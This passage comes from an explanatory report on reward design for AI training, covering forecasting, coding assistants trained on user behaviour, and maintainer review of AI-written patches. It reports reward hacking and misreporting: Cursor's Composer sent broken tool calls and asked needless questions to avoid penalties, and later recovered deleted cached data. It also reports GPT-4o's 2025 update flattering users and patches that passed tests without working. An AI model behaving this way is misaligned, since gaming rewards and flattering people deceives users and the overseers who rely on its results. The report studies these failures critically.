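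Some natural alternatives aren't proper scoring rules. If the reward were the probability that the policy gave to the actual result, forecasting 80% for an event with an 80% chance of happening would earn 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Forecasting 100% would earn 0.80, so the policy would learn to exaggerate.

### How little one event reveals

In the example, a forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 70% by only 0.01 per event on average. When the event happens, the better forecaster gains 0.05 on the other, and when it doesn't, loses 0.15. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.08, eight times the average. For the gap to reach two standard errors takes:

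events = (2 × 0.08 / 0.01)² = 256

Even with about 250 events, the test would detect a real gap of this size only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time, the standard used for the clinic patients, would take about 500 events. The events also need to be independent, unlike 250 questions about the same election night.

As with patients, training can make progress without confirming each small improvement. The difference is that events are far cheaper to collect.

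### What models have learned from past events

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 100,000 yes-or-no questions. About 10,000 came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and software generated the other 90,000. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because repeating questions led it to memorize the answers instead of learning to forecast.

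The team then tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, combining seven forecasts for each. The model's Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 before this training and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably much larger. Polymarket's prices scored 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. A version trained on only the 10,000 real questions scored 0.199, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the extra questions.

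In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 automatically generated questions. They used the log score, another proper rule, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. On 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score fell by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179.

Its calibration error also fell, from 0.22 to 0.10. A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. To calculate the error, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities, compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened, and average the gaps.

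The untrained model was hardly better than saying 50% every time. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as yes, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). If that held for these 293 questions, always saying 30% would score 0.21. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning that most things people ask about don't happen, although the score of 0.179 is clearly better than that alone would achieve.

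Training also improved a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines in March 2026, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions, with research on each one prepared in advance. Its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, matching the best general models Mantic tested. Without the prepared research and Mantic's forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points.

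By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are elite human forecasters, on the ForecastBench test. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported this in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but noted that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The leading systems also combine several models with web searches, so their results don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes.

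### Learning from tomorrow's news

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, their system issues 500 questions about the following day, drawn from 72 websites. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. At 20:30 the next day, programs look up the answers, calculate the rewards and update the model.

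The team trained three small models this way for eight days, then tested every daily version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. But the models could look up betting odds while searching, so some of the improvement might come from learning to find and copy them.

The system discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available by the deadline. That left roughly 1,300 scored forecasts a day. At that pace, reaching the 100 million attempts used to train Beam would take more than 200 years, compared with 250 years for Penda's clinics. But FutureWorld could expand with little human work. It already generates about 2,000 candidate questions a day, and it could collect more forecasts on each one. Those extra forecasts would be less useful than forecasts about new events, because all forecasts on a question are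 scored against the same outcome, which depends partly on luck.

A one-day deadline also rules out most of the questions that governments and companies care about. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got more training out of slow events by asking about each one on several dates, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, and the resulting model did better than one trained on a single date per event. However, a question about next year still takes a year to resolve.

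### The work left for people

Bosse and colleagues had AI agents do nearly all the work of writing and resolving questions. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents filtered them down to 1,499. Three agents then looked up each answer, and a fourth stepped in when they disagreed.

An expert resolved 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found four mistakes in the agents' answers. Two were wrong yes-or-no answers, and the other two were failures to cancel questions whose sources hadn't published the data. The researchers estimate that about 4% of their questions need cancelling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

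Resolving 100,000 questions by hand, at 13 minutes each, would take about 21,700 hours, or 11 working years. Checking one in a hundred would take about 220 hours. The errors that remain may do little harm. If 2% of answers were reversed at random, an event certain to happen would appear to happen 98% of the time, and the policy would learn to be slightly too cautious. It also couldn't learn to exploit the mistakes by writing persuasively if the model that looks up the answers isn't shown the forecasts, as in *Future-as-Label*.

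Leaks of later information are a more serious problem. Researchers often give a model search results dated before the cut-off. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's date filter doesn't reliably exclude later information. For 71% of 393 questions, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page gave away the answer. One question from 2021 asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023.

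El Lahib and colleagues then tested a model on 93 questions for which the search had found the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong clues. In training, a model would earn high rewards for finding leaked answers, a skill that is useless for real forecasts.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, generated forecasting questions from news reports. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting. The team automatically cut 745,000 draft questions to 52,000 and used archived news instead of live search, but they still filtered the final test questions by hand.

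Some leaks are harder to filter out. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. News reports stop mentioning it, so a system that generates questions from later news is unlikely to produce one about how the company will do. The existence of a question about a company therefore suggests that the company survived.

### Forecasts of 0% and 100%

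GRPO, a common training algorithm, can push a policy towards extreme forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper. It collects several forecasts for the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The standard version also divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which often makes training more stable but distorts forecasts.

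Suppose a policy makes four forecasts of the event that has an 80% chance of happening. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat forecasts with positive numbers in the table and less likely to repeat those with negative numbers.

| Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't | Average | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 | −0.11 |
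| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 | +0.64 |

Dividing the rewards by their spread changes the most encouraged forecast from the honest 80% to 90%. The rewards are three times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalties that should make the policy cautious.

In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, a model trained with standard GRPO put 39.3% of its forecasts within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. Removing the division cut that share to 7.9%, but the model then sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team reduced the problem by adding penalties for both. Several later projects also left out the division, so this objection has a fairly good answer.

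Lee and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for matching market prices as well as outcomes, because a price of 80% carries more information than a single "yes" outcome. But prices exist only for events that people bet on, and a model trained only to match them would have trouble making better forecasts than the market.

### Lucky guesses and the quality of research

Outcome rewards also reinforce bad reasoning that happens to lead to a good forecast. A random guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so Chandak and colleagues tried to make lucky guesses rarer by asking open questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gave a name and a probability q that the name was right. Its reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct name and −q² for a wrong one.

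But this gave the model little reason to attempt unlikely answers. If its stated confidence q matches its chance of being right, its average reward is q², so a name with a 10% chance of being right gets only 0.01. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding a point for every correct answer made unlikely answers worth attempting and cut this to about 4%.

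Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, removed the outcome from the reward. They had examined 150 attempts at 30 Polymarket questions and found that attempts with flawed reasoning were correct about as often as those without detected flaws. They saw this as evidence that outcomes are a poor measure of reasoning quality. It could also mean that some of the flaws didn't matter much, and 30 questions are too few to tell.

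The AI grader scores the policy's research against five sets of criteria: whether its searches were well aimed, its evidence reliable, its inferences sound, its probabilities justified and its notes accurate. Serious violations, such as inventing facts, get the lowest reward. The grader has no access to the outcome, so the policy can train on a question about next year without waiting for the answer.

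On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221 (lower is better). A note-keeping system improved this to 0.193, learning from examples brought it to 0.162, and reinforcement learning on the criteria brought it to 0.147. Market prices scored 0.134. Reinforcement learning helped more on ForecastBench, where it improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151. But with a second training algorithm, it barely changed the Polymarket score (from 0.162 to 0.160). Without the note-keeping system, the first algorithm barely helped on ForecastBench and made the Polymarket results worse.

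These criteria remove the wait by replacing the outcome with an AI grader's judgment. If the grader rewards research that looks thorough but doesn't improve forecasts, the policy will learn to produce it. At least in forecasting, researchers can check later whether the research the grader rated higher led to better predictions.

### Forecasting without acting

Scoring forecasts against outcomes takes so little human work because the outcomes resolve, as *Future-as-Label* puts it, "outside the model's control". An adviser's actions are supposed to change the outcome, so judging them requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. This is easy for a small investor. The woman with $20,000 can't move a share price, so the market's records show what would have happened if she had bought something else. But nobody can observe how a patient would have done on a different treatment.

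*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes, for example, that sending a message to one department can show whether it belonged there, but not which other department would have been right. Asking conditional questions helps only partly. A model can forecast unemployment both with and without a rise in interest rates, but only the forecast whose condition occurs can be scored.

Even an excellent forecaster can therefore give bad advice. Doctors gave the hypothetical drug mostly to severe cases, so a model that knows only who got it would correctly forecast more deaths among those patients. No amount of training on Brier scores would teach the model that the drug saves lives.

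## Coding assistants trained on what their users do

When a coding assistant changes a program, the person working on it usually reads the change, often runs it, and within an hour has kept it, rewritten it or complained. The company behind the assistant can record these reactions without hiring anyone to judge the work.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was building rewards from such records by 2025. The editor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but the training described here happened under the old name.

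### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor's simpler assistant, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, and the programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how to turn those keypresses into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

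0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The policy therefore gets the most reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and other factors.

The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Together, these figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Most of the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions.

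Each request to Tab provides very little information, because the suggestion is short and the user only accepts or rejects it, but Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, it takes about six hours to reach 100 million, the number of attempts in Beam's training run.

The data also has to come from the current version of the model. For each suggestion, the training algorithm calculates which adjustment to the model would have made that suggestion more likely. It multiplies the adjustment by the reward and averages the results. If the suggestions came from an older version, this average may not point towards higher rewards. Cursor therefore released each new version to users before calculating the next update. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours, enough time for 25 to 33 million requests.

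### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs by reading files, running commands and editing code in response to a written request. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trains it mainly in simulations of real sessions. But a simulation has to imitate both the computer and the user, and users are much harder to simulate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train on real users instead:

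1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to its customers.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond.
3. Cursor collects billions of *tokens* (chunks of text, often shorter than a word) from these sessions and turns the users' responses into rewards.
4. The training algorithm uses the rewards to update the model.
5. The updated model takes a set of tests, which include tasks from the daily work of Cursor's own engineers. These show whether the update has made anything significantly worse.
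6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a randomised comparison on users, this training made Composer 1.5's edits stay in the codebase 2.28% more often, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and shortened the delay before responses by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or margins of error, so it's hard to tell how reliable these gains are.

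They say that the reward is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. Suppose 80% of edits stayed in place before training and 81.8% did afterwards, a relative increase of 2.28%. Confirming that gain would take about 7,300 edits per group, by the formula used for the clinic patients. If the gain came from 20 equal updates, confirming one of them would take about 3 million edits per group. Training doesn't need to confirm each update, but a small batch could easily push the model in the wrong direction.

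Billions of tokens may also contain fewer judgements than one might expect. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) mentions training attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an average session with a user took 100,000 tokens, five billion tokens would cover only 50,000 sessions. Users would also sometimes delete a good edit because their plans had changed, or keep a bad one because they hadn't run it yet.

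### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. The first involved *tool calls*, the structured requests that Composer sends to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so those examples never earned a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task.

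Suppose a good result earns 1 and a bad one earns −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Discarding an example doesn't directly encourage what the model did, but broken calls could still become more likely, because training kept making failed attempts less likely and the probabilities of all the model's possible actions have to add up to 100%.

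The fix was to keep the broken calls in the data and count them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they noticed the problem.

The second hack was harder to correct. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification, because part of the reward depended on its edits and a question contains no code that could turn out to be bad. Cursor noticed this through its own monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the share of responses with edits from dropping steeply.

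Penalising all questions would have discouraged useful ones too, because some requests are unclear. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents, suggests that agents may ask too little. They asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users corrected or redirected them in nearly half. Composer's reward encouraged it to ask when the task was risky, whether or not the request was unclear.

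Both hacks let the model score zero instead of a negative number. Zero was the right reward when Tab showed nothing, because nobody had asked for a suggestion. But Composer's users had asked for something, so a policy that avoids every difficult task is no use to them.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

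The last point is true, but it depends on the reward capturing what users want, and both hacks worked because the reward did not. There is also no sign that users exposed either hack. Cursor's monitoring caught the unnecessary questions. Similar monitoring also works in simulations, where Cursor used AI tools to catch Composer 2.5 recovering deleted information from a leftover cache file and reconstructing part of another program by decompiling it.

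Users' objections can correct the model only if they affect its reward. A programmer is probably annoyed when the agent abandons a difficult job, but Cursor was discarding those examples from training.

A better argument for the claim is that users can react to problems nobody thought to test for. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted. It also describes their judgements as relatively hard to game, because those judgements depend on whether the work was useful. Training on signals from users' interactions improved the team's coding models on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one.

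This argument is strongest when a mistake shows up quickly. If the program crashes, the programmer knows that something is wrong however confident the assistant sounded. The argument is weaker for flattering advice, which can be wrong without any such immediate sign.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

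OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes including better use of memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were therefore probably only part of the cause.

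OpenAI tried the update on a small number of real users before the release, but this didn't expose the problem. The users seemed to like the update, and the company's automatic tests also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and had to choose between the experts' impressions and the users' approval. It went with the users' approval and later called this "the wrong call".

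OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the following weekend, so wider use may well have helped reveal the problem. This partly supports Cursor's view. But by then the update had reached ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week, and the people in the smaller trial had given it the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged.

In a statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would move the reward closer to outcomes, but a user who is pleased with bad advice today may still be pleased with it next month.

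### Rewards from watching time

A thumbs-up is a stated opinion, so a company might prefer to base rewards on what people do. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) tests this on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, by comparing two rewards for a model that recommends videos. One came from a learned reward model that combined several objectives. The other came directly from users' behaviour, mainly how long they played each video.

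Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the team compared each playing time with the same user's times for videos of similar length. Videos that ranked in the top quarter of a batch scored 1, those the user marked "dislike" scored −1, and the rest had no effect. The table shows how each method changed users' behaviour in the main app, compared with the previous system.

| Measure | Learned reward model | Reward from behaviour |
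|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% |
| Time watching videos | +0.54% | +0.61% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% |

Across the main app and a lighter version of it, the learned reward model did better on 12 of 16 measures. In both versions, the reward from behaviour did better on time in the app, the measure the developers consider most important. They used only this reward in the deployed system, to keep it simple. But a reward based on playing time would be expected to increase time in the app, so this result doesn't establish that people were happier with what they watched. Likes and comments rose more under the learned model, which could mean people were happier with that one.

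User behaviour also provides no feedback on videos that users never see. A user can't press "dislike" to report that a good new video is missing. When the developers sent all of a test group's requests to OneRec-V2, views of new videos fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in the lighter one. The new system differed from the old one in its design as well as its reward, so the reward may not have caused the drop.

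### What a kept edit shows

Keeping an edit seems closer to a result than watching a video does. Programmers want code for what it does, so they have a reason to remove code that doesn't work. Someone who runs an edit, sees an error and sends an angry message has given hindsight feedback. But a programmer can also keep an edit because it looked right, without anyone having run it, and in that case keeping it is closer to approval.

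Users may even keep code because replacing it is too much trouble. Suppose an agent writes 400 lines that work but duplicate code elsewhere in the project. Rewriting them would take an afternoon, while leaving them adds an hour of work whenever someone changes that feature. Many programmers would leave them, and Cursor's records would look the same as if the edit had been excellent. A policy trained on those records could learn to write code that is hard to undo.

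In *Echo* (2026), Dong, Liang and colleagues at Tencent relied heavily on the code that users left behind. After their model made a suggestion, they waited until the programmer moved on and recorded the code that was then in that spot. Another language model trimmed this code to the length of a single suggestion, and the team trained its own model to produce the trimmed version. The share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

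The system built by Dong and colleagues can stop recording as soon as the programmer starts editing another file. The final code, which they call "irrefutable ground truth", may therefore be recorded well before anyone knows whether it works. The improvement was also in how often programmers accepted suggestions, a judgement they make in a second or two.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users may only partly fix a poor answer, so a model that imitates the edited version could learn its remaining faults. One alternative is to assume only that the edited version is better than the original. Another is to score answers higher the less users edit them, but a bad answer would then get the top score if a user gave up and left it unchanged. A combination of methods worked best in their experiments, but the users were simulated.

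The choice of measure affects the kind of suggestions an assistant makes. According to *The road to better completions*, GitHub first optimised its Copilot assistant for the share of suggestions that users accepted. Because this could favour many short, simple suggestions, the company also began to measure how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning instead padded its suggestions with unnecessary comments.

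*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a test in which two such measures diverged. With a new model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (up 2.9%, with a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points), but the amount of accepted text still in place after five minutes fell by 11.6%, with a margin of 7.8 points. A company that counted only acceptances would have missed this drop. Both margins are several times larger than the 2.28% improvement that Cursor reported, although Cursor's test may have been much bigger.

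Users' behaviour also depends on the editor around the model. When Microsoft's developers stopped showing suggestions that users had already ignored, dismissals fell 22% with no change to the model. If a company changes its editor while training a model on dismissals, it could wrongly credit the model for a drop that the editor caused.

Microsoft trained this Copilot model with rewards from an AI grader and used people's behaviour only to test candidate versions. This avoids training directly on a noisy measure, but training then relies on the grader's scores instead of users' judgements.

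### Who does the judging

Cursor's users still do a great deal of evaluation. If Tab showed 100 million suggestions a day and each took one second to read, users would spend about 28,000 hours of skilled attention on them every day, or 14 working years. The users or their employers bear the expense of this labour, not Cursor, and the users would have to read the suggestions even if nobody recorded their responses.

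Learning from what users do removes most of the cost of collecting labels, and users have more at stake than hired labellers do. They are also the ones affected when an experiment goes wrong. A bad code suggestion usually wastes a few seconds, which is why Cursor, unlike a clinic, can try new versions several times a day.

The company's staff still have to decide which behaviour to count, build the software that records it and correct the reward when the policy exploits a loophole. Microsoft's developers did 208 reinforcement learning runs and tried 24 candidate models on users before they finished the unified Copilot model, even though an AI grader supplied the reward.

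### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Composer usually gets a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. They argue that feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. As of March 2026, they planned to adapt the training to this change but had not yet done so.

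Rarer feedback makes credit assignment harder. An agent might make one bad tool call among hundreds and still finish the job, so the mistake would barely affect the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct such mistakes individually. It inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, just before the mistake and calculates how the hint changes the model's choices. It then trains the model to make similar choices at that point without the hint. This can correct a mistake that has already been identified, but the user still has to judge whether the finished work was any good.

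For long tasks, the Qwen team used an AI agent to inspect the finished code and check it against the specification over several rounds. Training on examples the agent selected worked better than training on a random sample of the same size. The team still calls building a faithful evaluator for such tasks an open problem.

The judging that users do for free may also become less reliable as the work gets longer. A programmer can judge a one-line suggestion at a glance, but checking several thousand lines from a background agent could take hours. Some users will skip the check and keep code they never read.

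## Software tests compared with the judgement of maintainers

Most software projects already check code automatically with a *test suite*, a collection of small programs called tests. Each test runs part of the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Running the suite usually takes seconds or minutes, even for a change thousands of lines long that no user would read in full.

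Passing the tests isn't enough to get code into a serious project. In open-source software, anyone can propose a change by opening a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers* decide whether to merge it into the official version. They want code that works and that other people can read and change later.

### Turning a bug fix into a reward

Suppose a calendar program treats 2100 as a leap year. A programmer fixes the bug and adds a test that checks that February 2100 has 28 days. To turn this into a training task, a developer restores the faulty code, gives the policy the bug report and hides the new test. *Fail-to-pass* tests like this one must fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. The task also includes *pass-to-pass* tests, which passed before the fix and must still pass, such as one that checks that February 2024 has 29 days.

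*SWE-World* (2026) gives the standard rule for scoring an attempt:

reward = 1 if all required tests pass, and 0 otherwise

Software can do most of the work of turning real bug reports and their fixes into tasks. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes a largely automatic process that produced more than 10,000 such tasks in nine programming languages.

A task can run correctly and still reward the wrong thing. In the calendar example, the policy could be rewarded for adding a special case for 2100 while leaving 2200 wrong. For Beam's software tasks, Reflection AI added a second review to look for incomplete solutions that could pass the tests. The review also checked that the tests enforced what the task asked for, and that the policy could work out every tested requirement from the description.

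### What the tasks cost

In an article for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain drew on information from 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare.

Some tasks also need a replica of a website or an application for the policy to practise on. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that website replicas often cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI had bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of around $300,000 for a good replica of a complex product such as Slack. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

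These prices look more reasonable when spread over many attempts. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of a task that a policy attempts 64 times in one training run:

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If a lab uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400 for 320 attempts, or $7.50 each. A $1,000 task adds only about $3 to each attempt. A maintainer who charged $100 an hour and spent 20 minutes on each attempt would add $33, or more than $10,000 over the life of the task. The figures for the task and the computing come from Erdil and colleagues, who work at Mechanize, which builds training tasks, so they have an interest in arguing that labs should pay more for them.

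Tasks eventually stop being useful for training. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so there is no training signal when they all pass or all fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least 2–3% of attempts to succeed, and one person suggested a lab might discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As the policy improves, the lab needs harder tasks, and people have to check those too. One founder said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while scaling up, and that experts were easier to find than to manage.

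At $200 to $2,000 each, the nearly one million tasks used to train Beam would have cost between $200 million and $2 billion. That cost is a strong incentive to build tasks automatically, even if people would write better ones.

### A small warning in 2025

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared software tests with human review in its *Research Update*. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time.

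METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none of those four included adequate new tests, three had missing or poor documentation, and one didn't implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix each passing attempt, about a third of the average time the maintainers had needed to do the tasks themselves.

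Four passing attempts are too few to say much about how often this happens, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects in question.

### Four maintainers review 296 patches

METR addressed both weaknesses in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These projects supply some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used, automatically scored test of coding agents.

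The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written *patches* (sets of code changes) covering 95 problems. The patches came from five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to decide, as they would in real life, whether to accept the patch or request changes, and to give their main reason. They could ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

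For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the automatic tests, and METR counted all the others as rejected. This would undercount acceptable patches if the tests rejected good work, so the maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 problems. They found an acceptable patch for only one of those problems.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. After METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers, the gap was 24.2 points. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

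The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Code quality.** The patch was too long, for example, or didn't follow the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch solved the problem but broke other code.
- **Core functionality.** The patch didn't solve the problem, or its solution had bugs, even though it had passed the tests.

The faults maintainers found in passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. Claude 4 Opus had fewer outright failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more patches whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

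METR also estimated the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains a fairly narrow range of task lengths.

### When maintainers reject code that was good enough before

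The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, again without being told where they came from. Their projects had already merged all of them, yet the maintainers accepted only about 68%.

Most of the rejected human patches were probably close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 patches as 90% of the way to something they would merge. The disagreement was mostly over small final changes, which one careful reviewer may insist on and another would not.

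METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as full marks:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI attempts accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%. The two published gaps imply that, on average across the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, which the adjustment raises to 33%. After the adjustment, maintainers would send back about 42% of the patches that pass the tests, compared with 61% before it.

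The correction assumes that reviewers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones, and it can't show which rejections were mistaken. It also rests on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR left out of its calculations. At the two ends of that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 or 30 points, so the tests would still pass too many patches.

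The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since only one maintainer represented pytest, it's impossible to tell whether the project or that person has unusually high standards. A policy trained on one maintainer's decisions could learn that maintainer's taste along with good programming.

### What the study leaves open

METR says it didn't find a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally get feedback and revise their patches. Better instructions might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they usually see beside a pull request. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, which is now well behind the best. METR's *Notes*, where it published the study, listed no repeat with newer models as of mid-November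 2026.

The closest thing to an update is *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. It describes a benchmark built with more than 20 open-source developers. For each task, a maintainer listed what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and patches that meet them all are also scored on other criteria, such as readability. Tests and AI graders apply the criteria, so no maintainer has to read each new patch.

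One task is to write a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the function, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made it an essential requirement that every line go through the function, so the model's patch failed.

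In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder version released in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Patches that miss any essential requirement score zero, so at least 45.5% of its attempts met every essential requirement. The score isn't directly comparable with METR's results, because FrontierCode's tasks are deliberately difficult and their descriptions leave more for the model to infer.

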